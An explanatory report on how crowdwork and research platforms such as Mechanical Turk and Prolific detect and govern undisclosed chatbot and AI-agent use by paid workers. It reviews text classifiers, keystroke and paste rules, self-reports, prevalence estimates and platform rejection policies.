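# How gig and crowdwork platforms detect and govern undisclosed AI workers

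## The platforms, the buyers and the kinds of hidden AI work

Gig and crowdwork platforms are websites where buyers pay people they never meet to do online work, such as answering a questionnaire, labelling a photograph, translating a page or drawing a logo. The buyer usually assumes that a person does the work, but that assumption has become less safe since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models (LLMs), which are AI models that produce text. A worker can paste a question into one of these chatbots and submit the reply. An AI agent is an LLM-based system that operates a browser or other tools, so it can open a questionnaire, fill it in and submit it without a person performing each step.

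The term "undisclosed AI worker" covers both an agent and a person relying on an LLM when their work is presented to the buyer as human work. These are different problems, and the evidence on agents is newer and more limited than the evidence on people using chatbots.

### Four kinds of platform, and why speed pays

A crowdwork platform divides work into small paid tasks and offers them to many workers. The best-known was Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), and two Amazon employees explained how it worked in ACM Queue in 2006. A buyer (Amazon's word was "requester") loaded tasks such as deciding whether a picture contained a dog, set a price of one cent or more for each, and deposited the money in advance, plus a 10% fee for Amazon. Workers were paid once the requester approved the answer. To guard against bad work, a requester could send the same picture to five workers and accept an answer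 as soon as three of them agreed. This check relies on careless people making different mistakes, so it could fail if workers all consult the same AI model and give the same wrong answer.

Research panels, such as Prolific and CloudResearch Connect, are pools of people who take part in surveys and experiments for money, typically a fixed reward per completed study. Researchers pay for the participants' own reactions.

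On a freelance marketplace such as Upwork or Fiverr, a client hires one person for a whole project, at a fixed price or by the hour, and the site takes a commission. The main kinds of work are writing, translation, programming and graphic design, according to Il Post's *Un caso lampante di AI che hanno sostituito il lavoro umano* (2026), an Italian overview of the trade. It also describes "autobidders", programs that read job adverts and send proposals automatically, so automation can be involved before any work begins.

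Data vendors such as Scale AI (through its platform Outlier), Surge AI and Mercor sell human feedback data, which AI developers use to train or evaluate their models. The vendors' contractors write examples and label, rate or compare material, working by the hour or by the task depending on the project. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) contrasts MTurk, which paid a few cents a task, with these firms, which sell curated workforces and expert annotation.

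Most of this work is paid by the task, so people who work faster earn more. Suppose a study pays $1.50. An attentive person who takes ten minutes earns $9 an hour, while someone who takes three minutes earns $30 an hour if enough studies are available. The temptation to rush is stronger where pay is low, as it was on MTurk. IEEE Spectrum's *Mechanical Turk Revisited* cites a 2017 paper that put the median wage there at about $2 an hour, with only 4% of workers earning more than $7.25. PsyPost reports that some people treated MTurk studies as a full-time job, completing hundreds a week and trading tips on how to finish quickly. Hourly contracts weaken the incentive but don't remove it, because a contractor who finishes early can bill the full hour or start on a second job.

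Before LLMs, rushed work looked rushed, and the buyer could refuse to pay for it. An LLM can produce careful-looking text just as quickly. For two decades researchers took careful, coherent answers as a sign of good data, but *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a review of the problem in psychology, argues that this rule of thumb no longer holds.

### Mechanical Turk from 2005 to 2026

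MTurk began as a way to find duplicate products in Amazon's catalogue. Around 2000, the catalogue had tens of thousands of them, and Amazon's engineers could not write software that found them all. Venky Harinarayan, an Amazon manager, patented a solution. As IEEE Spectrum describes it, a central computer splits the job into small pieces, such as 100 product pages for can openers, and sends each piece to a person over the internet. The system worked well enough inside Amazon that Jeff Bezos decided to sell it to other companies.

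Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) launched in November 2005 with the slogan "artificial artificial intelligence" (Bolt, 2005, *Amazon creates Mechanical Turk AI program that asks humans for help*). It was named after an 18th-century chess-playing automaton with a chess master hidden inside. An MTurk task looked like an ordinary computer call to the buyer's software, but a person supplied the answer. Early pay was "mere pennies" a task, according to *Pennies for Web Jobs* (MIT Technology Review, 2006), and quality varied so much that requesters were already hiring several people per task to be sure of one good answer.

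Social scientists then discovered they could recruit participants there cheaply. By 2016 MTurk supplied the data for nearly half of the studies in top psychology journals, according to figures in *Evaluating CloudResearch's Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality*. Serious quality problems surfaced in 2018. That year Amazon also tried to reposition the service as a source of labelled data for AI training, but AI laboratories now tend to use specialised vendors with vetted experts, as The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"* (2026) notes. Researchers' favourite filter had been to admit only workers whose past tasks had a 95% approval rate. *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data* found that by 2024 those workers' data were practically no better than anyone else's, possibly because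 requesters reject work so rarely that nearly everyone qualifies.

Amazon closed MTurk to new customers on 30 July 2026. On 25 August it announced that the whole service would shut on 30 September, which it did. Kauffman, a former MTurk worker and organiser, writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026) that only a fraction of users saw the banner announcing the closure, and that most of the workers she met heard about it from one another. Requesters had until 30 October to approve or reject outstanding work, after which approval was automatic, according to Amazon's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026).

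Amazon has not said that AI caused the closure, and its notice cites only an "assessment" of its programs. Krista Pawloski, an organiser among MTurk workers, attributed it to years of decline as Amazon put fewer resources into the platform and rivals drew workers away. Il Post mentions that some observers attribute the July decision to AI. If they are right, the most likely explanation is that buyers began giving simple tasks directly to a model and no longer needed the workers, which involves no deception. Several news reports mention the closure alongside a 2023 estimate that up to 46% of MTurk workers were using AI, but the closure is not evidence of AI fraud.

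### From corrected grammar to an agent with its own account

"Using AI" can mean very different things, and a single task shows the range. Say a research panel offers $1.50 for a survey on local transport. Most of it is multiple choice, but one question asks for a few sentences on whether the town should close its main shopping street to cars. The AI's share of the work could be any of these:

1. The participant writes her answer and has an LLM correct the spelling and grammar. The opinion and the reasons are hers.
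2. She types "against, because of parking", an LLM drafts a paragraph, and she edits it. The verdict is hers, but some of the reasons may be ones she had never thought of.
3. She pastes in the question and submits whatever comes back. She still opens the survey and ticks the multiple-choice boxes herself.
4. An agent completes the entire survey, boxes included. She starts it and collects the money.
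5. An agent runs the account for weeks. It picks studies, answers the screening questions about age and occupation, and keeps those details consistent from one study to the next, while the account's owner does little more than withdraw the earnings.

The first three produce AI-assisted answers, which a person submits but an LLM partly or wholly wrote. The last two are the work of an AI agent. This distinction affects which detection methods work. A test of mouse movements may miss a person who pastes in a chatbot's paragraph, because she still moves the mouse herself. Text analysis can't detect an agent that only ticks a box, because there is no prose to analyse.

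*Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* draws a different distinction, which matters for what the data mean. It separates AI use that shapes the response process itself from use that changes only how the response is expressed. By that standard, correcting grammar with AI is mostly harmless (unless the study is about how people write), and problems begin when AI drafts the response.

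### Used, allowed, disclosed

Whether a worker used AI, whether the rules allowed it and whether the buyer knew are separate questions, though arguments about hidden AI work often conflate them. A copywriter whose client doesn't object to AI may use it every day without mentioning it, so the use is permitted but undisclosed. A survey participant who breaks a ban on chatbots and admits it when asked on the last page has disclosed a breach. Someone who uses no AI can still be accused of it if a detector wrongly flags her writing.

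Platform rules can be unclear about which uses of AI they allow. Amazon's *Participation Agreement* required MTurk workers to use their own "human intelligence and independent judgment" and forbade "robots, scripts, or other automated methods as a substitute" for it. This wording does not mention LLMs. Pasting in a chatbot's whole answer looks like a substitute, while using one to correct grammar probably is not, and a chatbot's draft that the worker then edits could be judged either way. Individual buyers may also set stricter or looser terms than the platform.

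Detection tools help answer only the first question. Even a correct finding that an LLM wrote a paragraph does not establish whether the worker broke a rule or misled anyone, so a platform that suspends accounts on such a finding has to settle those questions some other way.

### What the buyer was paying for

Undisclosed AI use can make some purchases worthless without harming others. The transport researcher wants to know what residents think. If an LLM wrote an answer, she has a plausible opinion that didn't come from any resident, and reading it more closely won't help, because the text may have nothing wrong with it. AI answers also distort the totals. If 30% of residents strongly oppose the closure, but a tenth of the responses come from a model that always picks a moderate option, the survey will show only 27% strongly opposed. A larger sample doesn't fix this, because the number of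 AI responses grows in proportion. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* warns of this kind of effect, in which even modest contamination shifts estimates of public opinion and makes extreme views look rarer.

A client who buys a logo is in a better position because he can judge it by looking at it. If he likes it, and did not ask or pay extra for hand-drawn work, the designer's use of an image generator may not have harmed him. But in the United States, for example, where copyright requires a human author, he may be unable to stop a competitor from copying an image that a machine made alone.

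Labelling tasks fall somewhere between the two. Whether a picture contains a dog has a correct answer, so a correct label is useful whether a person or a model made it, though the buyer could have got it more cheaply from the model directly. If the buyer wants to know which of two chatbot replies people prefer, the task is much closer to the survey. In some studies, AI use is part of what the researcher wants to observe. Someone studying how people now write job applications, for example, might want them to use their usual tools.

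### Bots, click farms and careless people

These platforms had bad data before LLMs. Its sources include scripted bots, which fill in forms by fixed rules without understanding the questions, and click farms, where people complete surveys indiscriminately for money. Researchers have not always distinguished between the two. For example, *Automated Bot Detection Using Bayesian Latent Class Models in Online Surveys* calls both "bots".

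Ordinary participants also stop paying attention sometimes. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Problematic Respondent Behaviors*, MTurk workers said they started studies without paying full attention to the instructions 10% of the time, compared with 13% for campus participants and 12% for people from the wider community. All three groups gave estimates of around 30% for other participants, so the self-reported figures are probably too low. MTurk workers were similar to the other groups on both measures.

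The word "bot" caused confusion in 2018, when researchers noticed a wave of nonsensical MTurk data. Moss and Litman's *After the Bot Scare* traced the data to foreign workers who used server farms to hide their location. *The shape of and solutions to the MTurk quality crisis* (Kennedy, Clifford and colleagues, 2020) also pointed to virtual private servers, which are rented remote computers that let people enter studies fraudulently.

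The dispute resumed in 2022, when the psychologists Margaret Webb and June Tangney reported that only 14 of their 529 MTurk participants (2.6%) were valid and blamed bots for the rest. Cuskley and Sulik (2024), in *The Burden for High-Quality Online Data Collection Lies With Researchers*, called the central claims "radically misleading". Their objections, which the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* sets out, are mostly about method. Webb and Tangney had used raw MTurk data without basic quality filters, counted people who never finished, and paid too little for a long and boring survey. They also treated a failed attention check (a question that tests whether the participant is reading) as the mark of a bot, although bored humans fail those checks too. A second reply, *Too Anecdotal to Be True?*, also blamed the study's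 design choices. Sulik expects 5% to 10% of data to be junk, depending on the platform.

The more direct evidence comes from *The Bots Ruining Social Science Are Not Bots at All* (Jaffe, Moss and colleagues, 2026), which investigated who was behind the bad answers in four studies over five years. The researchers showed problematic respondents pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English, and 96% used the Indian English names, such as "brinjal" for eggplant. The respondents also shifted their guesses about the height of Mount Everest after seeing a low number, as people tend to do. The team then invited suspicious participants to video interviews, which human participants attended.

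The interviews are weaker evidence than they seem, because a person who runs a script can also join a video call. The picture test is stronger evidence, because a program following fixed rules cannot name a pictured eggplant in any dialect. Leib Litman, one of the researchers, co-founded CloudResearch, which sells participant screening and so has a commercial interest in the conclusion that vetting people solves the problem. Even so, the claim that nearly all bad responses came from bots looks wrong for the period in question, which ended in 2023. But the result is weak evidence about agents that can understand the questions.

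### Two error rates

A test for AI work has a detection rate, which is the share of AI-made submissions it flags, and a false-positive rate, which is the share of human submissions it wrongly flags. Judging a test requires both rates, because a test that flags everything has a perfect detection rate but is useless. The Association for Psychological Science cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which AI-detection tests had a false-positive rate of about 2% among verified humans.

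With a 2% false-positive rate, the share of flagged submissions that are honest depends on how much of the work is AI-made. If 50 of 1,000 submissions are AI-made, a test with a 90% detection rate catches 45 of them and wrongly flags 19 of the 950 honest ones, so about three in ten flagged submissions are honest. If only 10 are AI-made, the same test catches 9 and wrongly flags about 20, so more than two thirds of flagged submissions are honest.

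## Answers written with a chatbot: how they are detected and how common they are

Researchers can measure a test's false positive and false negative rates only on answers whose origin they already know. They almost never have such answers for AI-assisted work, because the buyer receives only the finished text. Most studies of how often workers use chatbots therefore rely on indirect signs: the wording of the answer, the worker's keystrokes, a human reader's impression, or the worker's own account. Published estimates range from 1% to 84%, mostly because the studies counted different things in different places.

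### Text classifiers

A text classifier is a program trained on examples of human and AI writing. It uses only the submitted text, not data on how the text was entered, to estimate the probability that an LLM wrote it. The researcher picks a cut-off probability above which an answer counts as AI-written.

General-purpose classifiers did poorly on crowdwork from the start. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) ran ten summaries they had generated with ChatGPT through the commercial detector GPTZero, which flagged six. OpenAI's then-current detector recognised only 26% of LLM-written texts. The team therefore built a classifier to detect ChatGPT's output in a single task, in which workers condensed the abstract of a medical paper to about 100 words. An earlier study had used the same task before ChatGPT was released, so its 128 summaries were certainly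 written by people. The team added the 16 original abstracts and 320 summaries that ChatGPT produced from the workers' instructions. After training on part of this material, the classifier correctly labelled 99% of the remaining texts, and 97% when the abstracts were also new to it.

Around 1 June 2023 the team paid 44 MTurk workers $1 a summary and ran the classifier on the 46 summaries they received. It labelled 21 of them (46%) as AI-written with a cut-off of 50% probability, and 15 (33%) with a cut-off of 98%. The much-quoted range of 33 to 46% comes from these two cut-offs. The uncertainty from such a small sample is wider, from 20% to 61%. The task was also close to a worst case, since it is tedious for a person and easy for a chatbot, which is partly why the researchers chose it.

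The 99% accuracy applies to summaries that the researchers generated themselves. Workers may have prompted ChatGPT differently or edited the result, so the team also checked the classifier against records of what each worker typed and pasted. Five workers had typed their whole summary without pasting anything, and the classifier labeled all five summaries as human-written. This is weak evidence, because a classifier that wrongly flagged a quarter of human summaries would still get all five right about 24% of the time. The evidence that the classifier catches ChatGPT text is slightly stronger. It flagged ten of the 13 summaries that contained pasted text but shared almost no wording with the abstract.

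Four to six weeks later the researchers repeated the task with 161 people on Prolific. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, turned the classifier's output into a prevalence estimate in three ways and got 33.3%, 35.2% and 35.4%. The last figure corrects for the classifier's two error rates. In its simplest form, that correction is

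estimated share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate).

If a test with a 90% detection rate and a 2% false-positive rate flags 8% of submissions, the corrected estimate of AI-made answers is (8 − 2) ÷ (90 − 2), or 6.8%. If it flags 2%, the estimate is zero, because honest answers alone would produce that many flags. The correction makes little difference when a third of the answers are AI-made, but it can reduce a finding of 2 or 3% to zero.

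In a larger experiment with 720 people on the same task, the estimate was 27.6% among those who worked without restrictions. Paste records again supported the classifier. In the 161-person study, it flagged 55% of summaries whose writers had pasted text and 9% of the others.

A classifier like this has to learn each task afresh, and it learns the habits of particular models.

### Keystrokes and pasted text

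A survey page can carry a small program that records key presses, copying, pasting, timing and switches to other browser tabs. Checking an answer then mostly means comparing its length with the number of key presses. If a 400-character answer took only 15 key presses, the text came from somewhere else. WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* advises researchers to log only how text was entered and never sensitive content.

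*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (Asher, Gold and colleagues, 2026) describes three Prolific studies, run between May and July 2025 with 928 participants in total, that used a program to record key presses. The program flagged anyone who pasted text or pressed too few keys for the length of the answer. The researchers then compared each flagged participant's key presses with the final text to judge whether the person could have typed it. About 9% of participants, or roughly 84 people, failed this check, even though the studies had measures to deter AI use.

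The manual check is good evidence that a text came from outside the survey page, but it can't establish that an LLM wrote it, and the researchers allow for "other forms of outsourced responding". They examined only flagged participants, so nobody knows how many the tool missed. In their simulations, undetected cheating at this level can shrink a measured effect by 10% and raise the required sample size by up to 30%.

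Estimates of chatbot use depend heavily on how strictly a study interprets its paste records. In a Prolific pilot described in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025), 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. Some of the answers were obviously a chatbot's (one contained the phrase "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do"). But the pilot cannot support the introduction's claim that up to 45% of submissions contained "evidently LLM-mediated" answers, because people also copy a question to look up a word, or move a sentence from one box to another. The 45% is an upper limit on the share of participants who used AI by copying and pasting, and it doesn't cover other ways of using AI.

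Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, worked out a stricter rule. They wrote a survey about delivery drones and privacy, with a mixture of multiple-choice and open questions, and ran five versions of it in July and August 2025. Three went to Prolific and two to MTurk, with about 50 people each and 250 in all. Participants knew that the page recorded their typing, and everyone was paid whether or not the researchers suspected them. Leaving out a version that disabled pasting, 30.7% of responses had at least one copy or paste, which the researchers considered too common to mean much. Their rule flags a participant who does any of the following:

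- copies text from the survey and also pastes in text from outside it, with both at least ten words long
- pastes at least once for every open question
- pastes text that contains a leftover from a chatbot's interface, such as the button label "Ask ChatGPT"

Each half of the first condition keeps a group of honest people from being flagged. Someone who runs her own draft through a grammar checker copies her own words, not the survey's. Someone who quotes the question in her answer pastes nothing from outside the survey. The second condition catches people who give the chatbot the question without copying its text, but it would also flag a person who writes every answer in a word processor first. Xu and Malkin think such people are rare, because browsers now check spelling. The rule misses a participant who uses a chatbot for only one or two answers and doesn't copy the question.

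Typing tests also need to allow for predictive text and dictation, which produce words without matching key presses. The test in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026) deliberately lets through paste patterns that look like autocomplete.

Cruder records are less useful. Xu and Malkin found that classifying participants by how often they switched tabs matched their main rule for 79.9% of participants, only slightly better than the 77% that flagging nobody would have matched. Mouse clicks were no help, since suspected chatbot users averaged 72 and everyone else averaged 69.

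### Human readers

Many researchers who catch AI-assisted answers do so by reading them. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowdworkers, and 44 had noticed LLM answers. Of these, 64% mentioned an AI-like writing style, 43% mentioned answers that were too fluent or generic, and 32% mentioned answers that closely resembled other workers'. Only nine researchers had ever had a worker volunteer that they had used an AI tool. Researchers who judge by style catch the answers that read like ChatGPT, but they can't find out which AI-assisted answers they missed or which of their suspicions were wrong.

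Xu and Malkin compared their paste rule with human judgment. Two researchers independently rated how likely each participant was to have used an LLM on a five-point scale, and an average above three counted as suspicion. The two raters' agreement was fair (0.718, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). They did not suspect 11 participants whom the rule or the participants' own admissions had flagged, and they suspected 6 whom neither had flagged. Most of those six were on Prolific, where Xu and Malkin's original method had flagged only five people across all three versions of the survey. The raters therefore added about as many suspects on Prolific as the original method had flagged, and nobody can say which method was right.

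Lebrun, Temtsin and colleagues (2024) had already tested how well people and automatic detectors spot AI-written questionnaire answers, in *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence*. They point out that before LLMs, the recommended way to expose a bot was to ask participants to justify an answer in writing. They found automatic detectors unusable, as Xu and Malkin report.

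### Asking the worker

The cheapest way to find out whether workers use chatbots is to ask them, but their answers depend heavily on how the question is asked. Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, asked about 800 Prolific users about their general habits, and 34% said they had used LLMs to help answer open-ended questions. The researchers had promised that admitting this would not affect eligibility for later studies. Zulkey (2024), in *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*, reports that about a quarter of these respondents used AI sometimes and fewer than 10% used it very frequently.

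Workers are less willing to admit using an LLM on a task they have just submitted than to admit using one in general. In the 720-person summary experiment, strict behavioural signs identified 31 workers as near-certain LLM users, but only 11 of them admitted it. If workers denied LLM use as often when asked about it in general, the 34% figure would imply that nearly every Prolific user relied on LLMs, which is implausible.

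In Xu and Malkin's survey, none of the 150 Prolific participants admitted using AI, including the five the paste rule had flagged. On MTurk, 19 participants (38.8%) said they had used it. The paste rule had already flagged most of them, but some of the rest may have been clicking at random. Xu and Malkin still count every admission as a flag, sensibly, because a false one is also a sign of bad data.

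In a larger and more recent survey of 2,500 Prolific workers, one in eight reported ever using AI on a study, much lower than the 34% in the earlier survey (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*).

### 8% on Prolific, 84% on Mechanical Turk

Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and MTurk, paying $1.25 on both and accepting only US participants with an approval rate above 98%. Their combined method (the paste rule plus admissions) flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk.

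These percentages represent 4 of 50 people on Prolific and 41 of 49 on MTurk. Chance alone could easily move the Prolific figure anywhere between about 2% and 19%, and the MTurk figure between about 70% and 93%, but the gap between them is far too large to be due to chance. The paste rule alone accounts for 39 of the 41 MTurk cases, so admissions contributed little to the gap.

It is less clear how many people are behind the MTurk figure. Twenty of the 49 MTurk participants connected from closely related internet addresses, which suggests some coordination, while nobody on Prolific did. *Is Crowdsourcing a Puppet Show?* (2025) examined two other MTurk studies and concluded that between 33% and 56.4% of the accounts were probably "puppets", meaning accounts that one person operates by hand alongside others. If something similar happened in this study, the 41 flagged accounts may belong to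 far fewer people with a well-practised routine. The result is therefore strong evidence that MTurk data were unusable by mid-2025, but weaker evidence that five in six MTurk workers had each started using chatbots.

Neither sample had a record of which participants had actually used an LLM. Xu and Malkin had tried to create such a record in the spring of 2025 by asking 88 student volunteers to take a survey, with a random selection of them using an LLM. But the students didn't behave like paid participants. For example, they never left the survey to visit other websites, and some pasted in several paragraphs where a real worker would have trimmed the text. The detection rule was therefore built from the same responses it classified, and its error rates are unknown. The survey also predates the wide release of browser agents, and the researchers found no sign of any.

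### Longer, smoother and more alike

Xu and Malkin compared 46 suspected chatbot users with 153 other participants across the four versions of the drone survey that allowed pasting. The suspected users' answers to a typical open question had a median of 31 words and touched on four themes, compared with 12 words and one theme for the others. Their answers were also more similar to one another in wording and meaning. When asked what drone operators should do with their data, 11.1% of the suspected users wanted it deleted, compared with 29.6% of the others.

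Two simple questions separated the groups surprisingly well. Most suspects answered "What's the shape of a red ball?" with some form of "sphere", while most other people said "round" or "circle". When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspects named a scientist, often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci. Only one of the other 153 people did, and the rest mostly named relatives, friends and performers.

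All of these comparisons between suspects and the others are almost the same as comparing MTurk with Prolific, because 41 of the 46 suspects came from MTurk and 145 of the 153 others came from Prolific. This probably explains why only 67% of suspects answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, against 91% of the others, even though ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all got it right when the researchers tried them. The most likely explanation, which Xu and Malkin also give, is that these people used a chatbot for the writing and clicked through the rest carelessly. Carelessness is a less convincing explanation for the dinner guests.

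Comparisons within a single platform give clearer evidence. In the Veselovsky team's Prolific experiment, summaries that the classifier labelled as AI-written scored 45.6% on a measure of how alike they were, compared with 27.1% for the rest. They were also better by one measure, keeping 40% of the abstract's essential keywords, compared with 31% for human summaries. Flagged participants in the keystroke studies also outperformed the others, by up to 1.5 standard deviations, but answered questionnaire scales less consistently.

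Chatbot answers also differ in tone from human ones. Zhang, Xu and Alvero compared human answers from three studies that predate ChatGPT with LLM-generated answers. The human answers were more concrete and emotional, and contained more dehumanising language about Black Americans, Democrats and Republicans. The LLM's answers were more neutral and more positive. These were simulated answers, and a worker who edits a chatbot's draft might put some of the dehumanising language back in. Even so, a survey of prejudice with many AI-assisted answers would underestimate it.

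The evidence on speed conflicts. Workers who use chatbots to save time should finish sooner, and in the Prolific experiment those who admitted LLM use took 21.9% less time. But the workers Xu and Malkin suspected of using chatbots took longer than the others, with a median of about ten minutes compared with six. That difference was not statistically significant (p = .118) and is confounded by platform, since MTurk workers might have had several tasks open at once. A minimum completion time, long a standard filter for careless respondents, is a poor test for chatbot use.

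### Chat histories matched to submissions

In a paper that appeared in October 2026, Sehgal and colleagues avoided most of this inference. They asked Prolific workers for their ChatGPT history and a list of their Prolific submissions with start and finish times, then matched the two. Their data cover 408 workers and 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026.

In 1.76% of those submissions, the worker sent ChatGPT at least one message while the study was open. Many of the messages were unrelated to the study, so the team had an LLM read each exchange and judge whether it concerned the task and whether ChatGPT supplied any part of the answer. The lead author coded 100 of these submissions and agreed with the LLM 88% of the time on whether ChatGPT had contributed. The team estimated that workers had AI assistance in 1% of submissions, with no detectable increase over more than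 three years.

Over the same period, 68% of the workers had made at least one assisted submission. The two figures are compatible because workers had completed about 1,750 studies each on average, and the 5% with the most assisted submissions accounted for 64% of the total. Those roughly 20 people had more than 200 assisted submissions each, while the other 388 averaged about seven.

The true figure could be much higher. Three quarters of these workers also used another chatbot at least monthly, and the researchers collected no histories from those services. Deleted chats would be missing too. Of 2,884 workers who qualified, only 767 shared a ChatGPT history, and 425 of those later added their Prolific records. Workers with something to hide had good reason to drop out. However, the study admitted only people who used ChatGPT every week, which may have raised the estimate, since just 63%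 of ordinary Prolific participants in a follow-up survey used it that often. Even if the omissions tripled the estimate, it would still be only 3% of submissions.

The histories also suggest that self-reports undercount ChatGPT use. If 68% of weekly ChatGPT users have had its help with a study, and weekly users make up 63% of the panel, then at least 43% of the panel has had such help. Only one in eight said so when asked. Part of the gap may exist because the donors had been on the platform unusually long and so had more chances to use ChatGPT. Some people probably also forgot, since someone who used ChatGPT on seven of 1,750 studies may not remember any of them.

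Half of the assisted submissions involved bounded answers, such as a rating, a choice or a number. Prolific's LLM detector covers only open-ended text, so it cannot detect chatbot use in these answers.

### Why the estimates disagree

| Study | Data from | Platform and task | Evidence | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | June 2023 | MTurk, 46 summaries | Text classifier | 33–46% of summaries |
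| Veselovsky and colleagues, Prolific study | Summer 2023 | Prolific, 161 summaries | Text classifier | 33–35% of summaries |
| Zhang, Xu and Alvero | 2024 or earlier | Prolific, past open-ended answers | Self-report | 34% of workers, ever |
| Asher and colleagues | May–July 2025 | Prolific, three studies | Keystrokes, checked by hand | About 9% of participants |
| Xu and Malkin | July–August 2025 | Prolific, drone survey | Paste rule and self-report | 8% of participants |
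| Xu and Malkin | July–August 2025 | MTurk, drone survey | Paste rule and self-report | 83.7% of participants |
| Sehgal and colleagues | December 2022–February 2026 | Prolific, all kinds of study | ChatGPT histories | 1% of submissions; 68% of workers, ever |

Much of the disagreement between estimates arises because some give the share of workers who have ever used AI and others give the share of submissions that contain it. A third of workers could have used AI at some time even if 99% of submissions contain none. The share of workers helps explain a platform's norms, but a researcher planning a study needs the share of submissions.

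The task matters almost as much. A third of Prolific workers seem to have used an LLM to summarise a medical abstract, and about a twelfth to answer a short survey on drones. Workers are probably less tempted to use an LLM in most Prolific studies than in either of these, which would explain why the average across all studies is 1%.

MTurk differs clearly from Prolific in the paste-rule comparison, but in 2023 estimated chatbot use on the summary task was similar on both, at 33 to 46% on MTurk and 33 to 35% on Prolific. Either MTurk got worse in the two years between, or a tedious enough task leads workers on any platform to use chatbots. The evidence doesn't show which explanation is right, and nobody can repeat the comparison now that MTurk has closed.

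The Prolific rows fall from a third in 2023 to under a tenth in 2025, but this may not reflect a decline over time, because the task, the detector and the definition all changed between those studies. The chat histories show no trend in either direction. None of these studies repeats the same task with the same method in different years.

Studies also differ in what they count as chatbot use. Xu and Malkin count any open answer written with an LLM's help, including a cleaned-up draft, because a researcher who sees only the answer can't tell whether the LLM wrote it or polished it. Sehgal and colleagues could read the chats, so they separated answers that ChatGPT supplied from answers it only polished. Rates also depend on when they are measured. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reply to Westwood* that rates measured before routine quality checks are higher than those in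 the data a typical researcher ends up with. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, so they have an interest in the lower number, though their argument is sound within its limits.

The single-digit figures are the better guide for an ordinary survey on a vetted panel, though about a third is still plausible for a long writing task. The high figures from MTurk shouldn't be applied to other platforms.

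### What workers give as their reasons

The most common reason people gave Zhang, Xu and Alvero for using AI was that they needed help expressing their thoughts. Many also said they used it when a study's instructions were unclear. In interviews with 17 online participants, cited by Xu and Malkin, Schirra and colleagues found that people used LLMs more to polish their answers than to create them. Rilla and colleagues suggest translation, saving effort and maximising pay as other likely motives.

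People tend to give respectable motives for what they do, and few will write that they wanted the money sooner. Those who admitted using LLMs on Prolific saved time, which suggests that speed plays some part. Habit also plays a part, since workers in the same experiment who often used ChatGPT in daily life were much more likely to use it for the task. Younger workers were somewhat more likely to use it than older ones.

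The two thirds of Prolific users who said they never use LLMs for open-ended answers tended to give moral reasons. Janet Xu, one of the researchers, told Zulkey that many of them saw it as cheating and a disservice to the research. Users who were newer to Prolific, male, Black, Republican or college-educated were more likely to say they had used AI. If these groups actually use AI more, deleting every AI-assisted answer removes a larger share of their responses, and the remaining answers may no longer represent the population the researcher set out to sample.

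## Bans, requests and technical barriers on research platforms

Deleting AI-assisted answers after a study wastes money and can skew the sample, so researchers would rather stop participants from using chatbots. Platforms forbid chatbots and punish their use, and many researchers add requests and obstacles of their own. Experiments suggest that these requests and obstacles reduce chatbot use moderately, and that lower use doesn't always mean better data.

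### What each platform forbids

Prolific bans AI tools unless a study's description or consent form explicitly asks participants to use them. Its undated help page *Can I use AI assistance tools in my submission?* lists ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Claude among the forbidden tools. The rule doesn't distinguish between drafting an answer and polishing one, so on a plain reading, participants who have a chatbot correct their grammar also break it.

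CloudResearch does not appear to publish an equivalent ban for Connect, so researchers who want no AI use should say so in their study's instructions. In *Connect for Researchers*, the company promises "AI-content detection" on every study. According to *Data Integrity and Security on Connect*, researchers can also flag participants, whom the company then investigates and may remove. CloudResearch states that it can't see the answers people give in researchers' own surveys, so its detection presumably relies on separate screening questions.

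Under Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Acceptable Use Policy*, workers who broke the ban on automated answering risked suspension and the loss of their unpaid earnings. Amazon reserved the right to act even if it only suspected misuse.

### When a researcher may refuse to pay

In *What to do with flagged responses?*, Prolific asks researchers to distinguish between rejecting a submission and excluding a response. Rejection withholds the participant's pay and damages their record, and people with too many rejections lose access to the platform. Exclusion only leaves the response out of the analysis, and the participant still gets paid. Suspicion of AI use is enough to exclude a response but not to reject it.

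The main evidence Prolific accepts for rejecting a submission is a failed "authenticity check". These checks are optional and work in surveys hosted on the survey tool Qualtrics or on Prolific's own task builder. The LLM check looks for behaviour such as pasting and tab-switching on free-text questions, and the bot check looks for AI agents. Each rates a submission's authenticity as High, Mixed or Low. Prolific advises researchers to approve submissions rated High, judge Mixed ones case by case, and reject Low ones after a brief manual review. Researchers who are unsure can refer the case to Prolific's support team.

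Prolific's *Who should I reject?* also lists failed attention checks, clear lack of effort and exceptional speed as grounds for rejection. The speed rule will rarely catch anyone, because it applies only to people who finish at least three standard deviations faster than the average. If a survey takes ten minutes on average, with a standard deviation of four minutes, the cut-off is minus two minutes, so no one could be rejected for speed.

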